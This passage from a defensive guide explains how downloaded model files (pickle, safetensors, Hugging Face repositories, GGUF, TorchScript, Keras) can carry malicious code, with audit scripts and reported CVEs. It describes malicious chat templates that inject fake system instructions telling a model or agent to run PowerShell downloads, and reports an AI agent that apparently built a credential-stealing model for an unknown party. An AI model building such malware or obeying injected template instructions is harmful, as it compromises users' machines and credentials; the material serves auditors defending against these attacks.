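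These figures depend on how rare malicious files are. If only 10 of the 100,000 were malicious, DITTO would still raise about 700 false alarms, and only 1.4% of its alarms would be real. An alarm deserves much more weight than it would in a routine scan if someone already has reason to suspect the file, for example because it came from a stranger who asked the user to turn off weights-only loading.

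DITTO is accurate but slow. At 4.2 seconds per file, it would take nearly five days to scan all 100,000 files on the laptop that Qin and colleagues used, while PickleScan would take under six hours. A company could run PickleScan first and then run DITTO only on the files that PickleScan flagged or couldn't read, which would take less than two days. DITTO would then miss any malicious file that PickleScan had passed. PickleScan passed none in this test, but its lists can't cover every function that an attacker might use.

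The auditor can also save time by grouping alarms. Hundreds of YOLO files may cause the same alarm because they all use `getattr` to fetch `forward` from a Detect module. After checking one, the auditor can write a rule that accepts this exact combination of global, object and attribute. A rule that accepted every use of `getattr` would remove more alarms, but it would also accept a file that used `getattr` to run a command.

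## Code execution through other model files

Many developers avoid the dangers of pickle by publishing weights in a format that contains no instructions. This removes one route for an attacker, but a downloaded model is usually a folder of files. The files besides the weights may include Python code, settings that specify which code a library fetches, and a small program that formats the user's messages.

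### Safetensors

Safetensors, Hugging Face's alternative to pickle, became a project of the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, as announced in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). According to docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, a file consists of an 8-byte number, a header in JSON (a common text format for data) and the tensors' bytes. The number gives the length of the header. Here is a complete header, from an example in the library's source code on docs.rs:

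```json
{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

It describes one tensor, called `test`, with two rows and two columns of 32-bit integers. The whole file is 84 bytes long:

| Bytes | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | `3C 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 60 bytes long (3C in hexadecimal) |
| 8 to 67 | The JSON text above | Name, number type, shape and position of each tensor |
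| 68 to 83 | 16 zero bytes | Four integers, all 0 |

The offsets in the header are relative to the start of the data, which is byte 68 of the file. Each integer takes up 4 bytes, so the number in row r and column c, both counted from zero, starts at byte 68 + 4(2r + c). For example, the number in row 1, column 0 starts at byte 76.

The current library pads the header with spaces until its length is a multiple of 8, so it would write a slightly longer file of 88 bytes, with a 64-byte header. A few spaces before the data are therefore normal.

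The header doesn't name any functions, so the loader has none to call. The library rejects a header of more than 100 million bytes and checks that each tensor starts where the previous one ended and has the length its shape and number type imply. It also rejects a file whose size differs from the combined length of its parts, so the example file must be exactly 84 bytes long (8 + 60 + 16).

An auditor can repeat this last check without the library:

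```python
import json, os, struct, sys

with open(sys.argv[1], "rb") as file:
    length, = struct.unpack("<Q", file.read(8))
    header = json.loads(file.read(length))

print("notes:", header.pop("__metadata__", {}))
end = max(tensor["data_offsets"][1] for tensor in header.values())
print("unused bytes:", os.path.getsize(sys.argv[1]) - 8 - length - end)
```

For the example, the script prints empty notes and 0 unused bytes. The optional `__metadata__` entry contains free text, such as the name of the framework that saved the file. The library doesn't run this text, but other programs may use it, so it's worth reading.

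The comparison with the file size was added because of a security audit. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-week review by two Trail of Bits consultants, who found ten problems: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one undetermined. The library did not yet check for data after the last tensor, so one file could be valid both as safetensors and in another format, such as ZIP. Two programs could then read different models from the same file, and an auditor might approve one while the company's server ran the other.

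Hugging Face fixed this. EleutherAI, a research group that helped commission the audit of safetensors, reported in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that the audit found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. It also acknowledged that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

The finding of undetermined severity was that a malicious checkpoint could run code while a tool converted it from PyTorch format to safetensors. OSV's *CVE-2025-14926* (2025) describes a similar flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library, where a conversion function for one type of model ran user-supplied text as Python code. Anyone converting a suspicious checkpoint to make it safer should therefore use a disposable machine.

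Even a file format that contains no instructions needs well-written code to read it. The Safetensors reader is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, but other formats often rely on C++. ExecuTorch, which runs PyTorch models on phones and other small devices, uses C++ code to run its model files. Trail of Bits audited ExecuTorch, including that code, in early 2026 and reported 42 security findings, eight of them high severity, according to OSTIF, which arranges audits of open-source software.

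### Python files beside the weights

Safetensors covers only the weights. A repository can still include a script and ask the user to run it, which is how a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter spread malware in May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the fake copy's `loader.py` downloaded a program that steals passwords on Windows. The repository had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, but downloading it did not infect a computer unless the user also ran `loader.py` or `start.bat`.

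Custom model code needs less help from the user. Transformers includes code for many types of model, but someone who invents a new type can publish the code in the model's repository. The settings file `config.json` then names the code under `auto_map`:

```json
{
  "model_type": "demo",
  "auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_demo.DemoConfig",
    "AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_demo.DemoModel"
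  }
}
```

The second entry points Transformers to the class `DemoModel` in the file `modeling_demo.py`. Transformers refuses to import the file by default, but if the user passes `trust_remote_code=True`, it downloads and imports the file, which runs all its top-level code. Users of `torch.hub` face the same decision about trust. An entry can also begin with the name of another repository followed by two hyphens, in which case the auditor has to read the code in that repository.

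In November 2026 researchers at JFrog described an attack that used `auto_map`, in a report called *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a fake model named `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` on November 24. It contained a credential stealer instead of usable weights, and the attacker had prepared three ways to start it:

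| Location of the malicious code | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| Python files named under `auto_map` | Leaving `trust_remote_code` off |
| Two pickle files | Weights-only loading |
| The chat template, which formats messages for the model | Running the template in a sandbox, as Transformers does |

The stealer read its own environment variables and those of the first process in its container. It also looked for a login token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Blocking unknown websites would probably not have stopped the upload, since a machine that loads models normally has access to Hugging Face.

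JFrog concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built the model for someone it couldn't identify. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the stealer published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to find. Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

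One of the attacker's files was called `modeling_evil.py`, but other attackers will use less obvious names, so the auditor has to read the code. Ordinary model code imports PyTorch and Transformers, defines layers and does arithmetic. It does not need to read another process's environment variables or upload anything while a model loads. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but blocking their uploads. A training machine may need an exception, because many training scripts upload the finished model.

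### Flaws in the safeguard

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should prevent a repository's Python code from running. In 2026, researchers described flaws in two Hugging Face libraries that let that code run anyway.

The flaw in Transformers involved kernels, which here means fast compiled code for attention, a central computation in language models. Transformers can download kernels from Hugging Face as Python packages. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains that a private setting in `config.json` could make Transformers download and import such a package from a stranger's repository without warning the user. The model could work normally afterwards.

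INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, says it affects only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that have the optional `kernels` package. The narrower range seems more reliable because Pluto Security traced the flaw to a change in version 4.56.0. A tool that relies on INCIBE's range would raise false alarms about versions before 4.56.0.

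Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over six months, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. The number of exposed machines was therefore probably much smaller than 232 million, although the `kernels` count leaves out copies that came with ready-made container images.

Hugging Face released a fix on March 4, 2026, nine days after the report, but the public vulnerability record did not appear until May 24. Until then, an auditor who relied on such records would have found nothing wrong with version 5.2. The fix blocks two private settings and requires `trust_remote_code=True` for kernels from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred an allowlist, since a future version could add another dangerous setting. An auditor can search `config.json` for names that begin with an underscore, especially `_attn_implementation_internal`,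 which this attack used.

The other library, Diffusers, runs models that generate images, video and audio. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, trace its flaws to a check that ran too early. Diffusers first checked whether a repository contained custom code and later loaded the code in a separate step, so the two steps could disagree:

- In CVE-2026-44827, the check didn't recognize a certain file as custom code, but the loader ran it.
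- In CVE-2026-45804, the repository's owner could change its contents between the check and the main download. The gap was about 0.3 seconds in tests.
- CVE-2026-44513 covers three related cases. In two of them, the user loaded a model from a local folder and Diffusers skipped the check completely.

A gap of 0.3 seconds is too short for an attacker to reliably hit one chosen user, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly add malicious code for a moment and remove it until some downloads fell into the gap. Anyone who inspected the repository later would find it clean, so the auditor should keep the downloaded copy. Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed all these cases by moving the check to the point where the code loads.

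Zaban and Shani also found that Transformers may fetch newer code than the user approved. It prints a warning but runs the code anyway. The user can avoid this by naming an exact commit, as in this example with an invented repository:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "example/model",
    revision="0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567",
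    use_safetensors=True,
    trust_remote_code=False,
)
```

`use_safetensors=True` stops Transformers from falling back on a pickle file. A user who has reviewed custom code and wants to permit it can pin its version with `revision`, which also pins the version of the model files. If the code comes from another repository, the user also has to set `code_revision`.

### GGUF files and chat templates

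People who run language models on their own computers mostly download them as GGUF files, a format from the llama.cpp project. A GGUF file contains a short header, a table of metadata such as the model's type, a table of tensors, and the weights, in that order.

The metadata usually includes a chat template, a small program written in Jinja. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, which the template assembles from the separate messages. Models in other formats have chat templates too, often in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`.

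*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, for the security project Malspark. The scan found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads. The number of victims is probably much lower than the 2,400+ in the title, because one person can download a model several times and loading these models did no harm by itself.

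An account called Mir2k published two of the five. Each file had a Windows program after the last tensor, where loaders never read. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes the program as 11.47 megabytes of malware that steals passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency. The chat templates were clean until November 26, when the attacker replaced them with versions containing an instruction to begin every answer with a PowerShell command. A user who copied and ran the command would extract the program from the model file and start it.

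The other three models came from an account called timdedid and contained no hidden program. If the user's message included the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling the model to use PowerShell to download and run a script. This could work only if the user had connected the model to an agent with PowerShell access.

These attacks differ from code that runs on loading in how much else has to happen:

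| Feature | Effect of loading the model | What an attack still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes after the last tensor | None, because the loader ignores them | Someone or something must extract and run them |
| A template that adds instructions | None until the user sends a message; then the model's answers may change | A user who runs the suggested command, or an agent that can run it |
| Code under `auto_map`, with `trust_remote_code=True` | The code runs | Nothing |

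A template can also run malicious code on the computer if a program runs it without a sandbox, because Jinja templates can access Python objects. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* warns of this risk. llama.cpp does not use Python to run its templates, so this attack does not work there. The auditor therefore has to check both the template and the program that will use the model.

Reading a template is usually manageable. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, which tested malicious templates on 18 models and four programs, points out that anyone who reads a template can spot the added conditions. It is important to read the copy inside the file, because the one on the website may be different, as Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns. This script uses the `gguf` package to print every template in a file and count the bytes after the last tensor:

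```python
import os, sys
from gguf import GGUFReader

model = GGUFReader(sys.argv[1])
for name, field in model.fields.items():
    if name.startswith("tokenizer.chat_template"):
        print(name, bytes(field.parts[-1]).decode())

end = max(t.data_offset + t.n_bytes for t in model.tensors)
print("bytes after the last tensor:", os.path.getsize(sys.argv[1]) - end)
```

Up to 31 bytes at the end of a file are normally padding. Several megabytes there need an explanation, even if an antivirus program finds nothing. Antivirus programs did not flag the files from Mir2k.

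Templates often add text that the user didn't write, such as a default instruction to be helpful or a description of the available tools. Some also search earlier answers for the marker that ends the model's reasoning, to leave the reasoning out. A template is much harder to explain if it looks for an everyday phrase in the user's message or contains a web address or a shell command. The quickest check is to compare the template with the one from the model's original developer. If they differ for no clear reason, the user can substitute a reviewed template with llama.cpp's `--chat-template-file` option.

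Malicious models seem to be rare. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan included 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. The true number may be higher, because a scan finds only the tricks it is designed to detect. Faisal adds that Hugging Face disabled the five models, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

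### TorchScript and Keras

TorchScript is an older PyTorch format that stores a model's program with its weights, so that the model can run without Python. The program is in a restricted language that can't import Python modules, but it can call some PyTorch operations that read or write files. Users load TorchScript files with `torch.jit.load`, which has no weights-only mode. Each file is a ZIP archive, and the auditor can read the program in its `code` folder without loading the model.

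Keras has a Lambda layer that turns any Python function into part of a model. Developers mostly use it for small steps such as dividing pixel values by 255. When someone saves the model, Keras stores the function's compiled code in the file, and that code can run when Keras loads the model. In Keras 3, the `safe_mode` setting blocks such layers from loading by default.

The `safe_mode` setting has had flaws. According to CVE-2025-1550, a changed `config.json` inside a `.keras` file could make Keras call other Python functions despite the setting. Keras also ignored the setting for the older `.h5` format (CVE-2025-9905). Keras 3.11.3 includes fixes for both. An auditor can unzip a `.keras` file and search its `config.json` for "Lambda" and for modules outside Keras. If the file contains a Lambda layer, it is best to ask the author for the original source, because the compiled code is hard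 to read.

### What to inspect in each format

| Format | What is data | What can run | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch checkpoint | The tensors' numbers | Functions that the pickle names | The pickle's globals and their arguments |
| Safetensors | The header and the tensors | Nothing, unless the reader has a flaw | The file's length, the notes and every other file in the repository |
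| Hugging Face repository | Weights and most settings | Python files under `auto_map`, and scripts that the user starts | `config.json`, all Python files, the exact commit and the library's version |
| GGUF | Metadata and tensors | The chat template, normally in a restricted engine | The template inside the file, and any bytes after the last tensor |
| TorchScript | Weights and constants | The stored program | The `code` folder |
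| Keras | Weights and the description of the layers | Lambda layers, and functions named in the settings | `config.json`, the `safe_mode` setting and Keras's version |
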